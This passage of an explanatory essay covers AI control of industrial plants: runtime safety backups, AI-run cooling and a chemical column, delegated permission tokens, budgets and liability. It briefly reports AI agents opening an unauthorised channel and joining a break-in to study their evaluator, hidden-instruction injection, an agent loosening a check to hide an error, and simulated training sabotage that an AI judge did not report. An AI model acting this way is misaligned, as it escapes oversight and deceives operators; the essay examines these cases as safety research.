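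Hobbs and colleagues describe a case with a human in the role of the advanced controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio three times. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

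The designers ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots could switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to intervene only in the last second and a half before recovery became impossible. Similarly, a factory safety system that stops production for no reason gives staff a motive to bypass it.

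Engineers can map the recoverable states in advance, but for a complicated machine the region they map is usually much smaller than the true one, so the backup takes over more often than it needs to. They can also simulate the backup's response at every check, which takes computing power and an accurate model. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that such checks can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing the recoverable region as the main constraint on switching well.

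The backup and the switch must also work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the advanced controller. If the advanced controller, the backup and the switch all run on one computer and it crashes, nothing is left to take over, much as one blocked pipe disabled both safeguards.

### AI in charge of cooling

Google's data centres provide an early and well-known example. In 2016 Google's AI recommended settings for the cooling equipment and staff applied them by hand. The operators found this too laborious and asked whether the software could do it alone. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, discarded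 actions it had little confidence in, and chose the most efficient of the rest that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked that choice against its own constraints.

When the AI first took control, cooling was 12 per cent more efficient than before, and nine months later it was about 30 per cent more efficient. These figures come from Google and compare the AI with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of the gain. Google also gave up some savings for safety by holding the AI to a narrower range than it might have allowed.

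*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, better-designed trial of a similar system, run with Trane, a company that supplies building controls. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good results, in this case low energy use. The researchers ran the AI and Trane's conventional program on alternate days for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, although engineers had tuned the conventional program beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as two field experiments and not as evidence of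 wide, lasting use.

### AI in charge of a distillation column

Distillation columns can hold large amounts of flammable material, so a control mistake may do much more harm than leaving an office too warm. The column in this trial, at Yokkaichi in Japan, purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control had never worked well for two of its valves, and operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and is now part of ENEOS Materials.

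The control-equipment maker Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator of the plant. For about six months the model only suggested valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that people had to do little more than monitor it and that the product met its specifications throughout. After almost a year of further operation, the plant formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

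The model has now run for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a 2026 Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier," according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored coverage. Fixed rules limited the model's commands, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown stayed active.

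Operators could also stop the AI at any time, though some were unsure whether they had the authority to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that several operators phoned during the first 35 days to ask if it was all right to switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

These accounts all come from companies with an interest in the result, and none includes a count of how often an interlock acted. If no interlock acted, the record is good evidence that the model controls this column well, but little evidence of whether the safeguards would have caught a serious mistake.

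Some recent designs give AI less control over the valves. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves when the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn, regardless of the AI's forecast. The researchers tested the forecasts on data from releases in a rectangular channel, not on a ship, and the average error was a little under twice the sensors' margin of error.

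The shutdown's logic is independent of the AI, but in this design both use the same sensor readings. A sensor that reads low could make the AI's forecast falsely reassuring and also delay the shutdown.

| System | What the AI did | Machine that could overrule it | People who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Controlled cooling equipment | Local control system, which checked every action | Operators, who could leave AI control at any time |
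| Two commercial sites, 2021 | Set temperatures and flows, switched equipment on and off | Building management system, which could modify an action | Building managers, mainly through the limits they set |
| ENEOS column, 2022 to 2026 | Moved two valves | Fixed limits, interlocks and emergency shutdown | Operators, who could return to conventional control |
| Hydrogen refuelling, 2026 (design) | Forecast the spread of a leak | Emergency shutdown, which ignores the forecast | Operators, who decide whether to act on it |

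Only the chemical plant comes close to the safety engineer's full arrangement, in which AI directly controls hazardous equipment and a separate safety system serves as a backup. In the cooling projects, the ordinary local control system, rather than a separate safety system, could reject the AI's commands.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

A simple machine can enforce only the limits somebody has given it. The managers at the two cooling sites could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they found it very hard to list every possible problem beforehand. Luo and colleagues eventually worked with 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Some limits on actions conflicted, so that at times no action was permissible, and the engineers had to ask the managers which ones they needed. Other limits were so tight that the conventional program broke them too.

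Software can guarantee only one of the two kinds of limit. It can always block a chiller setting below a given temperature, but it can only predict whether the water in a pipe will be too warm in an hour, and the researchers accepted that the AI would sometimes get this wrong.

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hidden infeasibility" for cases where a real constraint is missing from both a system's data and its objective. The temperature of the neighbour's frozen stock was such a constraint. The energy agent had no reading of it and no instruction to protect it, so a plan that ruined the stock counted as a good one.

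Safety engineers can reply that they do not need a complete list, because a safety system has to cover only the hazards that could do serious damage. Comfort in a clinic has many aspects, but the pressure at which a steel vessel bursts is known from its design. For everything less serious, a company can start with a narrow range and widen it with experience, as Google planned to. This is a good answer for a single vessel but a weaker one for a chain with several owners, where serious damage may happen at a site that nobody on the design team has visited.

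CISA and its partners write that as operators gain experience, software thresholds can move from fixed values to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This may well find faults that a fixed limit would miss. But if the detector is a trained model, it is not the simple, fully tested machine the argument depends on, and it would be safer to add it to the fixed limits than to replace them with it.

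### When stopping does harm

A simpler, independent machine is easiest to justify where stopping is safe. A truck can usually brake, and a reactor's feed valve can usually close. But the factory's pump had to keep running, and on a power grid, the automatic trips that protect individual machines can spread a blackout.

The usual reply is to choose a different safe state. An aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air can circle instead, and the factory's float switch would run the pump at full speed. This works as long as the same response is right whenever the backup might act. But running the pump at full speed, which is right when the tank is empty, is wrong when a pipe has burst. A backup that has to distinguish these situations needs more sensors and logic, which makes it harder to test. Aircraft designers have met the same problem. The F-16's system for avoiding the ground needs only one manoeuvre,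 while a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine.

### Who chose the limits

A veto determines which machine's command takes effect when two conflict, but people decide beforehand what the veto will protect. The plant manager presumably chose the pump's limits with the factory's own freezers in mind, and nobody consulted the neighbour. A perfectly reliable safety system would still have enforced those limits. IEC 61511 describes how to meet a risk target but leaves the target itself to the law and the company.

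Safety engineers have a fair answer to part of this objection. Each limit in a safety system is a number in a document that also records the reason for it and who approved it. A neighbour, an inspector or a court can read the document and ask why the limit was not higher. The trade-offs inside a trained model are much harder to find, let alone dispute. But this helps only if outsiders can see the document, and a company may have no duty to show it to them.

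The power to suspend a limit matters as much as the power to set it. Technicians sometimes have to bypass safety systems to test them, and a plant under pressure to produce may leave a bypass in place. CISA and its partners list the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks of adding AI to industrial plants. If an energy agent can write to the controller that holds its limits, it ultimately controls those limits, regardless of the intended design. A physical key can prevent this, provided someone removes it.

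### Standards for AI in safety functions

Keeping AI outside the safety system is partly a choice and partly a result of missing standards. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a joint technical report from the two main international standards bodies, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail.

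Flehmig and colleagues explain that the report sorts systems by usage level and technology class. Usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where it is outside the safety function and separate enough not to affect it. Engineers can use existing methods to develop and review the AI fully in class I, partly in class II and not at all in class III. The researchers designed their hydrogen system to fit level D because existing standards are enough there.

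For AI with more influence, the report suggests a conventional backup, a supervisor function that restricts the AI to a safe set of actions, or several models that vote. The backup and the restricted set of actions closely resemble runtime assurance. Voting needs more care, because models trained on the same data may make the same mistake at once.

A stricter document, TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the project for the requirements in May 2024, and the comment period on a draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the document as under development. Carmakers already have a published specification, ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how they use it to derive safety requirements for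 an AI component from those of the vehicle and from failures they discover in use. Until TS 22440 appears, a factory owner who wants AI inside a safety function has to persuade an assessor without an agreed set of requirements.

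## The view that permission should be passed down the chain with each task

A safety system responds to the state of the equipment, regardless of who sent the command. At the frozen-food factory, a float switch would have kept the tank from running dry, but the aggregator's forgotten remote access would still have given an outside company control of a pump it had no right to operate. Some computer security researchers would fix this at the link by attaching to each command a permission for that specific task. The controller, or a device in front of it, would refuse any command without one.

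The case for this view rests on Bucci and Lu's claim that software without explicit controls acts up to the limit of what it can do. A July 2026 incident described in Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) gives the claim some support. About 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cyber security tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system that was evaluating them. These agents were being tested on hacking, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an energy agent would exceed its permissions. It does suggest that planning to keep agents apart gives weak protection if a route between them stays open.

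Unrestricted access also helps attackers. AI agents read documents and messages from outside, and *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) warns that somebody can hide instructions in them. If the aggregator's software had unrestricted access to pumps at 67 sites, one forged notice might stop them all. Permission to run one pump for one hour within a narrow range of speeds would limit the damage, though it would not prevent the attack.

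### What a permission contains

The usual form is a token, a small, digitally signed file of statements. The issuer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A token for the factory's pump might contain the following.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whose authority the holder is using | Plant manager's system |
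| Holder | Which machine may use it | Energy agent |
| Allowed actions | What the holder may do, and to what | Set the cooling pump to 40 to 100 per cent speed |
| Conditions | When the permission applies | Tank at least a third full |
| Onward delegation | How many more times somebody may pass it on | Once |
| Expiry | When it ends | Six o'clock this evening |
| Withdrawal | How to find out that the issuer has cancelled it | Factory's list of cancelled tokens |

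*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a working version for AI agents. The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block of the token. Each agent that passes the task on adds a block that names the next agent, narrows the permission and gives a reason for the handover. The receiving system checks every block and rejects the token if any block widens the permission given in the one before. With such a token, the command that reached the factory's pump would have carried the name of whoever authorised the slowdown and the reason for it, as well as a speed.

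The checks are fast. On a laptop, Prakash's software verified a simple token in about 0.05 milliseconds and one with five handovers in about 0.75. It also rejected all 600 attempts to cheat it, 100 for each of six methods. Ordinary signed web tokens stopped four of the methods but missed a handover beyond the permitted number and a blank reason. Prakash chose the methods, and the two that ordinary tokens missed target features those tokens don't have, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

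Permission is harder to withdraw than to verify, because a controller can check a signature without contacting anyone but learns of a cancellation only if a message gets through. Prakash mostly avoids the problem by using tokens that last less than an hour. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for networks of agents, includes in each delegation the longest withdrawal delay its issuer will tolerate, and recommends a live check for high-risk actions. Shortening a token's life also makes machines more dependent on the issuing server. A five-minute token needs 288 renewals a day, and if the server goes down for six minutes, every machine that depends on it loses its permission.

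A cancellation may also arrive while a machine is acting. Bucci and Lu accept that this is unavoidable and want the rules to specify whether the action may finish. An office program can usually stop immediately, but a crane with a load in the air should put it down first.

Cancelling a permission is different from switching off the agent. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes the mandate to act for somebody from ownership of the agent, and notes that a supplier may run an agent whose mandate comes from a customer. If the factory rents its energy agent, it can withdraw the agent's authority over the pump, but perhaps only the supplier can shut the agent down.

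### The containment rule

Whatever a system may do must fall within what somebody delegated to it. If an agent holds a parent permission *p* and issues a child permission *c*, the rule requires:

- actions(*c*) ⊆ actions(*p*), and the same for the equipment or data they affect;
- budget(*c*) ≤ remaining budget(*p*);
- expiry(*c*) ≤ expiry(*p*);
- remaining handovers(*c*) < remaining handovers(*p*).

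*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* contains the first three conditions. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling agents built on language models, adds the fourth and tightens the first by requiring a child permission to cover exactly the same action and resource as its parent. If the rule is followed at every link, the last agent in a chain cannot have more authority than the first. The number of remaining handovers also falls by at least one each time, so a chain that starts with three remaining can have at most three handovers.

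Comparing budgets and dates is simple arithmetic, but comparing actions requires knowledge of the plant. For example, permission to "manage energy use in building B" might or might not include slowing a pump that also cools a neighbour's cold store. Software can determine this only if somebody has listed what the phrase covers, and that person may not know about the neighbour.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a limit based on the agent's job. At each handover, the receiving agent gets only the part of the parent's permission that its own role also allows. If the energy agent tried to pass its control of the pump's speed to an agent whose role is to read vibration sensors, the second agent would get no control over speed. The surrounding infrastructure calculates the permission, so neither agent can change the result. An agent that needs more authority than its parent has must get it from somebody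 who holds it.

### Six orders and one budget

Suppose the factory's scheduling agent gives a maintenance agent 10,000 euros for the month's repairs. The maintenance agent lets a purchasing agent place orders of up to 2,000 euros each. This obeys the containment rule, because 2,000 is less than 10,000. The purchasing agent then places six orders of 2,000 euros. Each order is within its permission, but together they cost 12,000 euros, which is 2,000 more than the maintenance agent was given.

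A limit on each order does not limit total spending. In Prakash's design, the budget in a token caps only that token's spending, so the software that runs the agents has to keep the total. *AGENTCAP* assigns this to a gateway, a checkpoint that every action must pass through, which looks up the remaining budget each time. After five orders nothing remains, so the gateway refuses the sixth. If there are several purchasing agents, the gateway must check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents might each see that the last 2,000 euros are available and both spend them.

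Even a running total can fail when messages go missing. Suppose the supplier receives the fifth order but its confirmation never arrives. After a wait, the software treats the order as failed and returns 2,000 euros to the budget. The purchasing agent spends the money on a sixth order, and then the supplier fulfils the fifth. The factory again owes 12,000 euros, although the sums looked right at every step.

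Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, solve this by never treating silence as a refund. Their ledger must always satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money for an order with an unknown outcome is quarantined. In the example, 8,000 euros are committed and 2,000 are quarantined, which leaves nothing available, so the sixth order cannot go out. The 2,000 euros return to the budget only if there is reliable proof that the supplier did not act on the order. If no proof comes, the factory may have to write off part of its budget without having spent it.

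Zhu and Wang also prove that agents that lose contact with each other cannot safely share one unallocated sum. The factory would have to divide the money beforehand. If two purchasing agents get 5,000 euros each, each can place two full orders of 2,000 euros and has 1,000 left over. Together they can place four full orders, while a shared budget would have paid for five. Zhu and Wang tested their design with a model checker, which searches through a program's possible states, and with deliberate crashes, but not in a company's purchasing system.

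Physical limits can work the same way. A large electric motor may overheat if it starts too many times in an hour, so three agents that are each allowed to start it twice could together damage it. But a running total helps only with quantities that somebody has thought to count. Five orders of solvent could stay within budget but exceed what the storeroom's fire permit allows. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the general problem as individually authorised steps adding up to a result that nobody approved.

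### Long chains and unquestioned orders

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats permission as one part of handing over a task. The handover also settles who is responsible, how the parties will monitor the work and how they will verify the result. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments.

Under this view, permission depends largely on whether a task can be undone. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the system may give the task to another agent, but if the task is critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person. In the factory, the same agent might be free to draft a repair schedule but need fresh approval to drain a tank. For critical infrastructure, Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to begin just before a task and end with it, and to require approval from a person or third party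 where appropriate.

They also worry that instructions may lose their meaning in a long chain. Management researchers call the range of orders that an employee carries out without thinking the "zone of indifference". An AI agent has a wide one, because it generally complies with any request that doesn't break a definite rule. As chains grow longer, each agent may become "an unthinking router" that passes on a small misunderstanding to the next. This happened at the frozen-food factory, where no system or person between the grid operator and the pump checked what the water was for.

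Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is allowed but doubtful in context, and to challenge it or ask a person. They admit that people who are asked too often will start approving requests without thought, so the questions should become more demanding only when the task is critical or the situation uncertain. An agent that could judge this reliably would be very useful, but a token can't give it that judgement.

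They propose "liability firebreaks" at set points in the chain to preserve accountability. An agent that reaches one must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and ask the human principal to renew its authority. Software has no money of its own, so in practice a company must take on the liability. The aggregator could be a firebreak if its contract made it pay for any damage at the sites it calls on. It would then have a good reason to ask the factory about the tank. Halting is safe for a purchase order but may not be for a pump that has to keep running.

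Another of their rules is to delegate only tasks whose results somebody can verify, and to split up other tasks until somebody can verify each part. This would catch an agent that falsely claims to have done its work. It would not have helped the neighbour, because the factory really did make the cut.

### Permissions that come with duties

Plants usually attach duties to the permissions they grant. A technician may disconnect a level sensor for testing, but must tell the control room and reconnect it afterwards. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue that the policy software companies use today handles such duties badly because it can only allow or deny an action. Their system, AgenticRei, has four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation in particular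 circumstances.

In one example, an agent may install software on a company computer only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of security. AgenticRei intercepts the request, allows the installation, tells the agent about the duty and starts a timer. If the deadline passes, AgenticRei raises an alert. The language model takes no part in deciding whether to allow the action.

The system also needs a way to settle conflicts between rules. Suppose a factory forbids slowing its cooling pumps in hot weather, but lets the grid operator request it in an emergency. A higher rule can give the emergency permission priority and require a credential signed by the operator itself. Programs that merely run through a list of rules might apply whichever rule comes first, even if the other should take priority.

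Joshi and colleagues' prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulates credential checks. A more basic limit is that software can block a forbidden action but cannot make an agent perform a duty. If the maintenance agent never reconnects the level sensor, the alert comes after the tank has been unprotected for the permitted time. Having the controller reconnect the sensor automatically would be safer for a duty this important.

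### Machines that bid for work

Researchers were writing rules for machines that hand work to each other long before language models. In the contract net protocol, which dates from 1980, one machine announces a task, others bid according to what they can do, and the announcing machine picks a winner. A busy or unsuitable machine can decline to bid. The winner may divide the task and announce the parts the same way. Permission thus comes from an agreement about one job.

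German industry has turned this into a guideline. Industrie 4.0, the country's programme for connecting factory equipment, uses asset administration shells, standard digital descriptions of a machine through which other software can read its data and call on its functions. VDI/VDE 2193, which two German engineering associations published in 2020, gives these shells a common message format and a bidding procedure. A shell that needs a hole drilled sends out a call for proposals. Other shells reply with an offer or a refusal, and the first accepts one offer and rejects the others. (Whether the deal binds two companies in law is a separate matter.)

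Bidding decides who will do a job, but not who was entitled to request it or bid for it. A compromised machine could bid low for every task and then do none of them. Work on "electronic institutions" from the 1990s onwards addressed this by giving each participant a role. Pablo Noriega modelled a Catalan fish market, where the price falls until a buyer stops it. Software between each agent and the others passes on only the messages that the agent's role allows at that stage of the auction. A buyer cannot open a sale, for example, however it is programmed.

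*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) extends this kind of formal rule to several levels, so that a program can check whether a local rule would break a more general rule above it. If the rules conflict, the program looks for the smallest change that would remove the conflict. The case studies include EU law on data retention and fundamental rights. A factory might use such a check to find out whether its energy rules contradict its contract with the neighbour, if the contract were written in the same formal language.

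### The same models under seven institutions

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tests how much it matters who proposes, reviews and carries out the work. It organises AI agents along the lines of seven historical governments and compares each arrangement with a single agent. The tests used three language models, none of them among today's strongest. The first set of tests had 23 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or summarising data. The table gives average scores in per cent.

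| Arrangement | How work moves | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Fixed sequence, with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Fixed sequence | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Fixed sequence | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A reviewer can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
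| United States | Five review points can reject work | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Four units work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters decide by majority | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The best arrangement was different for each model. Tang China came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. Fei and colleagues emphasise gaps of more than 57 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements with the same model, but MiniMax's worst result came from the single agent. Its gap among the seven governments alone is about 45 points.

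The Tang arrangement with Kimi produced the most useful result for plant designers. Its reviewer rejected some plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks used up their 32 permitted steps without getting approval. To prevent such loops, the researchers' software can approve a plan automatically after a set number of rejections. That may be sensible for sending an email, but it would defeat the purpose of reviewing a command to a chemical reactor.

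A harder set of 104 tasks gave much smaller gaps, between 8 and 12 points, and different winners. This suggests that the first results depend heavily on the tasks. Chance may also explain some of them, since each combination was run only once on 23 tasks. The arrangements differ in how many agents they use and what instructions each agent gets, so the scores do not isolate the effect of structure. The tests measured finished work, not how well each arrangement keeps an agent within its authority.

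Törnberg gives another reason for caution about borrowing from human institutions, which often depend on people keeping one identity and caring about their reputation. An operator can copy an agent, replace it or restart it under another name, so Törnberg wants an identifiable person or organisation behind each agent to be accountable. A token can help by naming that organisation as its issuer, which would still be useful after the agent was gone.

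### What has run in a real plant

Bidding has the best industrial record. Around 2000, DaimlerChrysler installed a bidding system beside an existing cylinder-head line at an engine plant in Stuttgart. Software for each workpiece offered the next operation to the machines that could perform it, and a machine with too much work waiting stopped accepting more. One company owned all the machines, so the system's designers could assume that every bidder was authorized to take part.

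Plants also routinely use simpler permissions. Operators and engineers log in with different rights, and newer industrial protocols such as OPC UA can confirm which program is sending a command and restrict what it may change. These rights usually belong to an account and last until somebody removes them.

Tokens that agents narrow and pass on are at a much earlier stage. Prakash tried them with language-model agents, and the budget and duty systems are prototypes. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) is a draft internet specification that would let an agent create a narrower token without contacting the issuer. As of June, it was an individual submission with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which would have to adopt it.

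Neil, a reviewer on the task force's mailing list, soon pointed out that creating a narrower token leaves the broader one valid, so an agent at the end of the chain might get hold of the parent token and present that instead. A natural remedy is to tie every token to its holder, so that an agent has to prove its identity with a secret key before using one. *AGENTCAP* includes such a check at its gateway. The check would stop a thief who has only copied a token, but not one who has taken over the agent and its key.

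### Controllers that cannot check

Many controllers now in service cannot check a token. Modbus, a 1979 protocol still common in factories, in its original form has no way to confirm who sent a message, so any device that can reach the controller can write a new speed. A plant may keep such equipment for another twenty years, and replacing a working controller means stopping production and testing everything again.

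The usual answer is to put a gateway in front of the old controller. The gateway checks the token and then sends a plain command that the controller understands. This is practical, and one gateway can protect several machines, but it works only if commands cannot reach the machines by another route. Zhu and Wang's guarantees likewise assume that every protected action goes through the gateway. The aggregator's forgotten connection went straight to the pump controller, so its commands would never have passed through a gateway elsewhere on the network. Somebody has to find and remove such connections, which depends more on a careful survey of the plant than on cryptography.

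Speed is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Even if a small industrial computer took twenty times as long as Prakash's laptop, it would check a token with five handovers in about 15 milliseconds. That is too slow for a loop that adjusts a motor every few milliseconds, but the loop doesn't need a new token for each adjustment. The gateway can check the permission when an agent sets a new target and leave the controller to reach it.

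The plant also needs to decide what happens when a gateway fails. Bucci and Lu want systems to refuse any action they cannot verify, even during a network outage. Refusing new commands would be tolerable for the cooling pump if the controller kept the pump at its last safe speed, but dangerous if the controller treated the loss of permission as an order to stop.

### When the rules are silent

The issuer of a token cannot foresee every situation. Suppose a pipe bursts and the pump is flooding the factory floor. The energy agent's token allows pump speeds from 40 to 100 per cent, so the agent cannot stop the pump. AgenticRei would also block the stop command, because it denies any action that no rule permits. A human operator with the same written instructions would almost certainly press the stop button and explain later.

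Ibrahim and Li think it is hopeless to list every action an agent might need, and prefer to define the resources it may use. This leaves fewer gaps but makes each permission broader. An agent with unrestricted use of a pump could deal with a burst pipe, but could also drain a neighbour's tank.

Supporters can reply that emergencies should not depend on an AI agent's token. The safety system needs no permission to act within its own limits, and an operator can always use the stop button. For unusual but less urgent situations, the plant manager could issue a reserve permission in advance that expires quickly and automatically alerts the control room whenever an agent uses it. This is probably the best of the replies, though it covers only the kinds of emergency that somebody has anticipated.

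For anything else, the agent has to ask for more authority, and the rules must specify who can grant it. King treats this as a separate class of rule that determines when a change to the other rules is valid. In a chain with several owners, it may be unclear who has that authority. The factory can let its agent stop the pump, but its contract with the neighbour may require the water to keep flowing, and the aggregator has no authority over either of them. The companies would have to agree beforehand on who may extend an agent's permission and for how long.

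## The view that the company should answer for whatever its machines do

Supporters of a fourth view would make the company that deploys or builds a machine pay for the harm it causes. They would not ask lawmakers to write a permission for every situation, which nobody can do. The company could choose its own controls, such as a human approver, a float switch or a signed token.

Software cannot face consequences or pay for damage, but the companies behind it can, and they can also change how it works. Because they know their own plants, they may well find a cheaper precaution than a ministry writing one rule for every pump in the country. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for what a learning machine does, but the law can assign the cost of damage without settling that question.

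Economists express the incentive as a comparison. A precaution is worth taking if

*B* < Δ*p* × *L*,

where *B* is its yearly cost, Δ*p* is the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of an accident, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose the neighbour's stock is worth €200,000, and a second level switch costs €300 a year and lowers the chance of losing the stock from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The switch prevents an average of €1,600 of damage a year. A factory that never has to pay for the stock has no financial reason to buy the switch, but one that must pay in full does.

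### Accountability asymmetry

The prospect of discipline can make an employee more careful, but an AI agent has no career to lose. The people and institutions around the agent bear the consequences of its action, while the component that chose the action bears none. DeBardeleben (2026) calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. Engineers may retrain the agent or shut it down after an accident, but DeBardeleben counts this as engineering feedback rather than accountability.

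Better foresight does not remove the asymmetry. In one of DeBardeleben's examples, an agent is assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It may correctly predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will hide a real error, and loosen it anyway because its task is to make the run finish. A plant's maintenance agent could similarly raise an alarm threshold to clear its list of open faults.

DeBardeleben agrees that companies should be liable, but thinks liability alone is not enough. Liability affects the agent only through the company's choices about deployment, and "who pays after failure" is a different question from what stops a bad action at the time. The company therefore has to act on its liability by putting controls in place beforehand, such as narrow permissions, reversible changes and logs that the agent cannot alter. The process that proposes an action should not be its only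 reviewer, and a second AI model may be a poor reviewer. DeBardeleben cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report it because the judge shared the objection.

The paper is an argument from scientific computing and reports no experiments. A supporter of liability can fairly reply that a company expecting to pay has a strong reason to build these controls. But the company must also foresee the danger. The frozen-food factory was already liable to its neighbour under their contract, yet it relied on a single sensor.

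### One injury, three kinds of liability

Suppose a vegetable supplier uses an agent to schedule its deliveries to the factory, and the contract lets the agent call the factory's driverless forklift to the loading bay. One night a lorry arrives early and the agent calls the forklift, which reverses over the foot of a cleaner who works for an outside contractor. The agent didn't check whether anyone was in the aisle, and the forklift's scanner missed her because she was kneeling.

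| Kind of liability | What the cleaner must prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The supplier or the factory took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused her injury | Each company can argue that it reasonably relied on the other's machine |
| Strict, for a defective product | The forklift or the agent was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The manufacturers hold the technical evidence |
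| Strict, for keeping a dangerous thing | The forklift injured her, and the defendant was its keeper | Many countries have no such rule for factory machines |
| Vicarious | An employee of the defendant wrongfully injured her in the course of the job | An agent is not an employee |

In most countries, such claims ordinarily depend on fault. The supplier could argue that any decent forklift stops for people, and the factory could argue that nobody had told it to expect orders at that hour. If a court accepts both arguments, the cleaner gets nothing from either company.

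Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it was not careless. In France, for example, the keeper of a thing, meaning whoever has its use, direction and control, is generally liable for the damage it does. The factory owned the forklift and controlled how it drove, but the supplier's agent had just set its destination, so the two companies might dispute which of them was the keeper.

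Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. An English case from 1946 resembles the cleaner's. A harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a cargo-handling firm, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. By analogy, the factory would answer for how the forklift drove, and the supplier would answer for a careless order.

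The analogy has a gap, because software has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong that its owner must answer for. To close this gap, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested in 2019 that a company that gives a machine work a person would otherwise do should be liable for the machine as it would be for that person. The cleaner would then have to show that a human dispatcher would have been careless to send a forklift into an unchecked aisle.

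If she worked for the factory, workplace accident insurance in Germany and most US states would pay her without proof of fault, but she could not bring most claims against her employer. She could usually still sue the supplier and the manufacturers.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

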